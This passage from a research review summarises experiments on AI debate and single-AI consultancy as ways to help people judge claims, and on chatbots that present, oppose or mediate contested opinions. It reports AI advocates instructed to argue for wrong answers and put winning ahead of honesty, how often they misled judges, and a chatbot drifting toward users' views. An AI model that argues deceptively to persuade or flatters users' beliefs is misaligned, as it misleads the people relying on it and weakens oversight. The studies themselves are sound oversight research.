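Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6 percent of debates and 22.9 percent of consultancies. Among skeptical judges, debate's advantage was small enough to be due to chance.

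Judges scored better than 0.25, which anyone can get by always answering "one half," only after debates. The scores may exaggerate how badly judges did. Judges gave their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, and some may have chosen a number near 0 to show that they were guessing, when a pure guess between two answers should be 50.

Debate did little to improve the accuracy of judges who were already confident in their answers. The published rates imply that accuracy rose by 10 to 20 percentage points among judges who started with less than 70 percent confidence, but only from about 70 to 71 percent among those who started with more. Debates corrected a third of the more confident group's wrong answers but also overturned 13 percent of its right ones, which were more numerous.

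Mainstream judges who started with a wrong answer and kept it also became more confident, by about 10 points after a debate and 20 after a consultancy. This is less alarming than backfire, because in a debate one of the AIs had argued for their answer. But it fits the concern that an advocate for a person's existing view could give them reasons to keep a false belief.

The accuracy gap between skeptics and mainstream judges did not widen, but the trial was a weak test of polarization. The two groups began only about two points apart and ended the same distance apart. Their general views about the pandemic evidently did little to help them judge claims about antibodies or bats. The results therefore don't show whether a debate would change a skeptic's mind about vaccine effectiveness.

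The study's design also favored debate over consultancy. All 68 judges did the consultancies first, and the researchers then invited back the 51 who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well to judge debates. Practice and selection could account for part of debate's 10-point lead in final accuracy, and debate judges were already 1.8 points ahead before the AIs said anything.

### Debates about unfamiliar technology

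Carro and colleagues avoided practice effects by having each person judge only one session. The topics were ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic passenger aircraft, mirror-image molecules and controlled nuclear fusion. Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that people had or had not built supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two more specific statements, for example that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it had only funded research and then given up on the idea.

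Next, 92 people read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about the specific statements, and 80 questioned a single copy, a format called consultancy. The AI defending the wrong statement had to argue as if the wrong general belief were true. In one debate, it claimed that nobody had developed a reliable supersonic aircraft for commercial use, while its opponent pointed to Concorde.

The table divides participants by whether they started with the right or wrong general belief. Accuracy and confidence refer to the specific statements.

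| | Accuracy, before and after | Confidence, before and after | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, right general belief (47) | 61.7% → 70.2% | 55.3 → 66.2 | 4.3% | 12.8% |
| Debate, wrong general belief (45) | 20.0% → 44.4% | 61.2 → 69.6 | 4.4% | 28.9% |
| Debate, everyone (92) | 41.3% → 57.6% | 58.2 → 67.9 | 4.3% | 20.7% |
| Consultancy, right general belief (48) | 60.4% → 58.3% | 57.8 → 72.7 | 22.9% | 20.8% |
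| Consultancy, wrong general belief (32) | 37.5% → 34.4% | 57.0 → 74.4 | 21.9% | 18.8% |
| Consultancy, everyone (80) | 51.3% → 48.8% | 57.4 → 73.4 | 22.5% | 20.0% |

Debate corrected 19 people and misled four. Most of those it corrected had started with the wrong general belief, the opposite of what a backfire effect would produce. Consultancy changed about as many answers from wrong to right as from right to wrong, as expected when the adviser is right half the time, but it raised confidence more than debate did. After a consultancy, people's average confidence was about 25 points higher than their accuracy. After a debate, the gap fell from 17 points to about 10.

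Both groups were small, and the debate group began ten points behind the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. Chance could easily explain the difference between their final scores (57.6 and 48.8 percent). Within the debate group, neither the gain among people with the right general belief nor the larger gain among the others was statistically significant by itself.

In two other experiments in the same paper, another 232 people read debates of the same kind and answered alone before discussing the question with others. Among all 324 people, including the original 92, accuracy rose from 48.5 to 58.6 percent. Since they started near 50 percent, the gain is unlikely to be just a rebound from an unusually poor start. However, being misled was more common than in the original group alone. After reading the debates, 25 of the 157 people who had been right (about one in six) switched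 to a wrong answer, while 58 of the 167 who had been wrong (about one in three) switched to the right one. In one of the two added experiments, 13.3 percent of participants went from right to wrong, three times the share in the original group.

Discussing the debate in groups of two to four did not improve accuracy, which stayed at about 62 to 63 percent, but average confidence rose from 65.8 to 71.1. Voting worked better. When the researchers sorted individual answers into groups of three and weighted each vote by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it. Voting could be useful for training AI, since a company can pay for three judges, but not for someone judging alone, such as a person at home with a question about her health.

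Very confident judges were right more often than others, but less often than they thought. Of the answers judges gave with at least 85 percent confidence, 75 percent were correct.

### When a single adviser would be better

Consultancy is a harsh test of relying on a single AI, because few people would use an assistant that was wrong half the time. A more practical question is how unreliable a single AI must be before a debate serves people better. Rahman and colleagues did not calculate this, but their results allow a rough estimate.

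They reported consultancies separately by whether the AI was arguing for the right answer. Combining their figures for advisers who agreed and disagreed with the judge shows that judges were right 84 percent of the time after a truthful adviser (183 of 218 sessions) and 37 percent after an untruthful one (86 of 230). If an adviser is right with probability *p*, the expected share of right answers is

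0.84 × *p* + 0.37 × (1 − *p*)

By this estimate, people are right about 70 percent of the time with either a debate or a single adviser when the adviser's own accuracy, *p*, is about 0.70. A debate helps them more only if the adviser is less accurate than that. With an adviser that is right 95 percent of the time, people would be right about 82 percent of the time, so replacing it with a debate would lower their accuracy by about 12 points.

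The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- **People react to an ordinary assistant as they did to these consultants.** The consultants had instructions to put winning ahead of complete honesty. An assistant that is merely mistaken may argue less hard and be easier to doubt. If people were right half the time after talking to one, the threshold would fall to about 59 percent.
- **People do not learn how reliable the adviser is.** This is realistic when nobody tells them the right answers. Jones and colleagues found that without such feedback, an AI that had always been right persuaded people no more often than one that had always been wrong. People who did get feedback on a bad adviser would have less need of a debate.
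- **The debate and consultancy judges were comparable.** Subtracting the debate judges' 1.8-point head start lowers the threshold to about 66 percent. The calculation cannot remove any further advantage from practice or selection.
- **The questions are as hard as these, and all errors matter equally.** A wrong answer about a vaccine may matter far more than one about bats.

The threshold is also uncertain because the samples were small. If every session were independent, it could plausibly lie between about 58 and 83 percent, but each judge took part in several sessions, so the real range is wider. The same calculation gives a threshold of about 74 percent for mainstream judges and 63 percent for skeptics, who were harder for an untruthful adviser to mislead.

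Ordinary chatbots can fall on either side of this threshold. In the UNESCO tests described earlier, the best models were well above it on basic climate questions, so a person with such a question should usually do better with one good answer than with a debate. But models often dropped correct answers when users kept disputing them. Such a model could fall below 70 percent for people who start out doubting the science, and a debate might then serve them better.

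### AI judges and panels of judges

Developers could test paired advocates more cheaply by using AI models in place of users. Rahman and colleagues tried this by giving GPT-4o the backgrounds and COVID-19 beliefs of their human judges. After debates, the simulated judges were right up to 78.5 percent of the time, compared with 70.1 percent for the human judges. But the simulated judges gave the same answers as their human counterparts in only about two-thirds of debates, so a good result with simulated users would not guarantee one with real users.

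The AI judges that Carro and colleagues tested were even less like people. The researchers instructed each model to hold either the right or the wrong general belief and then showed it a debate. The table gives the share of correct answers before and after the debate.

| AI judge | Told to hold the right belief | Told to hold the wrong belief |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
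| GPT-5.2 | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 89.9% → 94.9% | 17.7% → 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% |

Debate pushed Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 further toward whichever belief they had been given. The change for Claude was small enough to be chance, but it recurred in all the panels of AI judges described below. This looks like polarization, whereas the opposite happened with human judges, among whom those who were mistaken improved the most. However, the models had instructions to answer from the assigned perspective and also to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons. A model that kept the wrong belief may have been following the first instruction rather than failing to be persuaded.

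Without an implanted belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 percent after debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Debate may do little to help a judge that already knows most of the answers. According to Carro and colleagues, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) similarly found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

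Some AI judges were also highly sensitive to the order of the arguments. When Gemma, a small open model, had been told to hold the right belief, it chose the right answer 95 percent of the time if the argument for it came first and 29 percent of the time if it came second. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no such effect. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), in which an AI judged moral and opinion questions, found that the judge favored the debater who spoke second when debaters took turns. Neither result shows how order affects people, but developers could easily avoid the risk by having both AIs write at the same time and varying which one appears first.

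Carro and colleagues also put AI judges in panels of three or seven, giving some members the right belief and others the wrong one. In panels made up of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, members in the minority gave way more often when they were right than when they were wrong. In three-member panels, correct minorities abandoned their answer 25.8 percent of the time, compared with 17.7 percent for mistaken minorities. Requiring the panel to agree lowered its accuracy from 49 to 44 percent.

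Panels of different models, with different personal backgrounds written into their instructions, did the opposite. In these mixed panels, when there were seven members, mistaken minorities gave way 27.8 percent of the time and correct ones 11.1 percent. The researchers changed the models and the backgrounds together, so they cannot say which helped. A company adding an AI verdict to each debate would have some reason to collect independent votes from several different models instead of letting copies of one model discuss the debate.

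### Why this says little about settled science

The trials show that people who are unsure of an answer often do better after hearing both sides than after hearing one unreliable side. They were not designed to test whether hearing both sides makes people doubt something they know. Rahman's team selected claims for which a non-expert would find both answers believable, and Carro's team looked for subjects that most people had not heard much about. In the trial by Michael and colleagues, judges began within five percentage points of an even split in 91 percent of debates. These are sensible choices for studying how to supervise an AI that knows more than its judge, but a trial cannot measure the loss of well-founded confidence if its judges had none at the start.

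The gains may not carry over to well-known facts. Suppose 95 percent of people know some fact and debates change their minds at the same rates as among Rahman's most confident judges, overturning 13 percent of right answers and correcting a third of wrong ones. Accuracy would fall from 95 to about 84 percent. At those rates, a debate improves accuracy only when fewer than about 72 percent of people are right to begin with. The real rate of harm is probably lower for something like the link between smoking and lung cancer, since people have heard the evidence from many sources and would not rely on the debate alone, but nobody has measured it. The experiments on false balance, which did use settled questions, give some reason for concern.

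Counting right answers would also miss people who became less sure without changing their answer. Carro and colleagues found that average confidence rose after debates, which suggests that hearing both sides did not generally leave people unsure. But average confidence started at only 58 out of 100, and it could have risen even if some judges became less confident.

Both recent trials ended when the judge gave a final answer, so neither measured whether corrections last or whether doubts grow later. Their debaters were GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5, which are well behind today's best models. Better debaters might help judges reach the right answer. Judges were more accurate after debates between Michael's skilled human debaters than after debates between GPT-4 debaters, and Khan and colleagues found that AI judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive. In both cases, though,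 the debaters could prove their points with verified quotes. When a dispute depends on more research than debaters can quote, a stronger debater on the wrong side could raise more objections that the judge can't check, as in the obfuscated arguments Barnes and Christiano described.

To test whether AI debates make people doubt settled science, a trial would need to include claims that most of its judges already know to be true. It would also need one group that hears no AI and another that gets a single accurate answer. It would have to record how likely judges think each claim is to be true, not just which side they choose, both immediately and some weeks later.

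## AI systems that present both sides of a contested opinion

When Rahman and colleagues tested AI debate on claims about COVID-19, they could score each judge's answer against the research. No such check exists for opinions on whether abortion should be legal or whether 16-year-olds should vote, so researchers measure whether people's opinions move, how open people are to the other side, and how far apart the two camps end up.

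### Reading a debate among AI characters

*Argumentative Experience* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested a system in which GPT-4 played several characters with different professions and viewpoints, who argued in rounds. Users could add, edit or remove characters. The study compared this system with a search tool that showed arguments for and against in two columns. Forty people at a university each explored eight questions, four with each tool, while an eye tracker recorded what they read. The researchers discarded one person's data because the recording failed.

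The main measure was the share of reading time that people spent on arguments against their own view, adjusted for the number of characters on each side. It averaged 52 percent with the debate and 54 percent with the search tool, which is not a significant difference. Opinions moved slightly from where they started with both tools, and no further with the debate than with the search tool. The score for opinion change, which is the change on a five-point scale multiplied by the person's confidence, averaged 0.40 for the debate and 0.47 for the search tool. A one-step change at medium confidence would score 3, so people moved by about one step in every seven questions. The study had no comparison group without a tool, so some of this movement may be noise.

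The debate's figures exclude cases in which someone chose characters who all agreed with each other and so read only one side. On average, people chose about one more character who agreed with them than who disagreed. Those who chose more opposing characters also changed their opinions more, though open-minded people would probably do both. A tool with one fixed advocate per side would at least prevent people from choosing only characters who agree with them.

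Shi and colleagues report one benefit, which they call a buffering effect. People who scored as more closed-minded on a questionnaire read less of the other side with the search tool, but not with the debate. This difference between the tools was not statistically significant (p = 0.085 for reading time). The published coefficients imply that, with the search tool, the opposing share was about 57.5 percent for the most open-minded group and 51 percent for the least, while with the debate it was about 52.3 percent for everyone. By these estimates, the debate would mainly have lowered the opposing share for open-minded people, by about five points, and raised it by only about one point for closed-minded people.

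### Talking to a chatbot that takes a side

In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 83 students talk with a chatbot about whether economic growth helps environmental protection. The chatbot was based on GPT-3.5, an old model. A balanced version answered each of the student's points with one argument for it and one against. An opposing version always disagreed, and a reinforcing version always agreed. Each student then discussed the same question with a person.

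| | Balanced | Opposing | Reinforcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their opinion after the chatbot | 31% (9 of 29) | 59% (16 of 27) | 33% (9 of 27) |
| Trust in the chatbot, from 1 to 7 | 5.49 | 4.56 | 5.17 |
| Replies to the person that expressed agreement | 39% | 31% | 49% |
| Replies to the person that expressed disagreement | 11% | 14% | 12% |

The opposing chatbot changed more opinions, but that does not make it better. A student who went from "agree" to "not sure" counted as having changed, so the 59 percent could include students who thought harder about the question, students who gave in, and students who ended up confused. A third of students also changed their answer after talking to a chatbot that agreed with everything they said, and the balanced chatbot changed no more opinions than that one. The study had no group without a chatbot, so we can't tell how many students would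 have changed their answer anyway.

The evidence is also weak. The difference between the opposing and balanced chatbots (p = 0.03) would not be significant after the correction for multiple comparisons that Song's team used elsewhere in the paper. The difference between the opposing and reinforcing chatbots was not significant, although Song's team described it as significant in the summary of results.

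In the discussions that followed, each student talked with a member of the research team who followed a script, disagreeing at first and then working toward a consensus. Every discussion continued until the two agreed, so the outcome could not distinguish the groups. The researchers instead counted expressions such as agreement and disagreement during the discussion. Students who had talked to the reinforcing chatbot expressed agreement more often than those who had talked to the opposing one. Open disagreement was rare in every group, so being contradicted by a chatbot did not noticeably make people more combative.

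Two students complained that the opposing chatbot switched sides when they did, as its instructions required. Song and colleagues suggest giving each viewpoint its own chatbot, which is how paired advocates work. Developers would still have to keep each chatbot arguing for its assigned viewpoint. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on 50 controversial topics in which most of the 266 participants debated a chatbot that began by opposing their view. Their opinions barely moved, but the chatbot's position drifted toward theirs. If an opposing advocate did this, the user would end up with both AIs supporting her view.

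### When an AI defends the person's own view

Few experiments have tested how people respond to an AI that argues for their own view, but *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026) came close. In this study, 527 Americans argued about issues such as voting by mail. Some defended their own view while an AI opposed it, and others had to argue against their own view while the AI defended it. A comparison group of 58 people wrote essays for one side or the other without an AI.

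People who defended their own view against the AI moved 0.20 standard deviations further toward the other side than people who argued against their own view. The gap between their feelings toward people who agreed and disagreed with them also shrank more, by 0.21. A combative debate did not make people who were defending their own opinion hold it more firmly, contrary to what Zhu and colleagues had expected, and it did about as well as a friendlier discussion. One possible downside is that support for democratic norms fell relative to support among people who wrote an essay for their own side.

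When the AI defended the person's own view, people moved no further than those who had worked alone on an essay against their own view. They also reported seeing the other side's perspective less well, by 0.53 standard deviations. This is some reason to worry that an advocate on the user's side would undo part of the opposing advocate's effect. But these people also had to argue for a view they rejected, with no second AI to help them, whereas a user of paired advocates could just listen.

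### Looking for a statement everyone can accept

An AI can also handle both sides without arguing for either. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built a mediator at Google DeepMind called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Groups of about five people in the United Kingdom used it to discuss policy questions:

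1. Each member privately writes a short opinion.
2. The AI drafts many possible group statements, predicts how each member would rank them, and puts forward those that do best in a simulated election.
3. Members rank these statements, and the AI returns the winner.
4. Each member privately writes a criticism of it.
5. The AI writes revised statements using the criticisms, and members rank those too.

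Members preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time. The groups also became less divided. Tessler's team measured agreement as the difference between the shares of members on each side, so a group split four to one scores 60 points and a unanimous group scores 100. The average rose by about 8 points, as it would if one group in five went from a four-to-one split to unanimity. In the first set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent.

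People in separately recruited groups read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator. Their division did not change, so seeing what the other side thinks was apparently not enough to reduce it.

Less division can mean that the minority gave in. The initial majority grew in about 30 percent of discussions, and the minority grew in 20 to 26 percent. The AI did not obviously cause this difference, since its revised statements gave minority opinions more weight than their share of the group. But it does not check facts, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that ill-informed opinions may produce an ill-informed statement. On a question with a right answer, the AI could produce a compromise between that answer and a wrong one.

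The team then ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Opinions shifted in a consistent direction on five of nine questions, but opinions on Brexit did not change. Support for reducing the number of people in prison, for example, rose from 60 to 75 percent.

A critique in Communications of the ACM argues that people who never interact are not deliberating, and that democracy requires exploring conflict as well as agreement. *Beyond Moderation*, a later Stanford working paper, tests a format in which people talk to one another online and vote on consensus statements that an AI writes and keeps updating.

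### Asking questions instead of arguing

In a Socratic dialogue, the AI asks questions and the person makes the arguments. *Beyond argumentation* (Enríquez, 2025) reports two experiments with 5,000 people on a platform built for studying public deliberation. The chatbot asked people to explain the arguments for their position and added no information. In the first experiment, people with extreme views on gun restrictions related to mental health who talked with the chatbot became more moderate than people who wrote reflections alone, used an AI to manage their emotions, or had an AI correct their grammar.

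The second experiment covered abortion, handguns and voter identification, with only the grammar tool for comparison. People with extreme views again became more moderate, gave more to causes across party lines and endorsed fewer extreme comments. The effect was largest for abortion, where the parties initially agreed most, and among people who were initially unsure of their views. A month later, the effect remained in some cases but not others. The transcripts suggest that people became more moderate because they considered other perspectives more, rather than because their arguments improved. Argyle and colleagues had found no clear effect from a chatbot that asked people questions about immigration, but that chatbot was meant to move them toward an assigned side.

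Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, tested whether answering questions about an issue helps prepare people to discuss it with others. They put 1,173 Americans into groups of three to discuss one of three policies, such as work requirements for Medicaid. Beforehand, some participants spent seven minutes talking to a neutral AI that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others spent the same time answering similar questions alone in writing or watching an unrelated video.

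| | AI questions | Writing alone | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their rating of the policy before the discussion | 30.1% | 23.0% | 17.4% |
| Average change by the end, on a seven-point scale | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Narrowing of the gap within groups during discussion | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.37 |

The AI seems to have brought forward changes that discussion would have produced anyway. Groups that had talked to the AI converged most, but the differences in the last row could easily be chance. Writing alone made people's views slightly more extreme than watching the video did. This resembles polarization, although these people had no opposing argument to react to, and it suggests that asking users to reflect by themselves is not a safe substitute for replying to them.

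Li's team also asked people how certain they were, which most of these studies did not do. The three groups did not differ significantly in certainty after the discussion. Discussions that followed the AI conversations scored 0.31 standard deviations higher in quality than those that followed the video. The scores came from the same language model that had asked the questions, though they largely matched the results of human checks and a second model.

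### Who argues, who replies and what the person does

| Format | Who argues | Who replies to the person | What the person does | Effect on opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI characters (Shi and colleagues) | Several AIs | Nobody | Chooses characters and reads | Slight movement, no more than with a search tool |
| Opposing chatbot (Song and colleagues) | One AI and the person | The AI, with counterarguments | Defends a view | 59% changed, against 31% with a balanced chatbot |
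| Group statements (Tessler and colleagues) | Group members, in writing | The AI, by revising a statement | Writes an opinion and a criticism | Agreement rose by about 8 points |
| Socratic dialogue (Enríquez) | The person | The AI, with questions | Explains a view | Extreme views became more moderate |

People changed their views least when nothing responded to what they thought. This fits the deliberative polls, in which discussion sometimes mattered much more than the briefing. The pattern is only rough, because the studies used different topics and measures, and the people who debated Jiang's chatbot hardly changed their views even though it replied to them. Spectators can also be swayed. In *This House Debates AI* (2026), people who rated formal debates between a language model and human experts tended to shift toward the side they thought had won, whichever side the AI was on. They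 may have picked the winner because it had already persuaded them.

When two AIs present the opposing sides, how they respond to each other can also matter. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) reports an experiment in which one AI tried to persuade another in front of a person. People found the first AI more persuasive when the second gave in than when it held out. An AI advocate that concedes too easily could therefore mislead the user, while one that never concedes would deprive the user of a useful signal when its side is wrong.

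A chatbot's party label can also affect polarization. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 Americans talk to a chatbot that presented itself as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them. Compared with an agreeing chatbot from their own party, an agreeing chatbot from the other party narrowed the gap between how warmly people felt toward their own party and toward the other by 5.3 points, or about 11 percent. A disagreeing chatbot from their own party narrowed it by 3.1 points, but mostly because people cooled toward their own side. Their opinions on the issue did not change.

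When paired advocates have party labels, the one from the user's party would normally defend her view and the other would attack it, as people expect. In Kim's experiment, a disagreeing chatbot from the other party also seemed to help, but the effect disappeared among people who had correctly identified its position. Developers might do better to leave the labels off, or to have each party's advocate sometimes argue the unexpected side. The benefit may still be brief, since nearly all of the effects in Kim's experiment had disappeared a month later.
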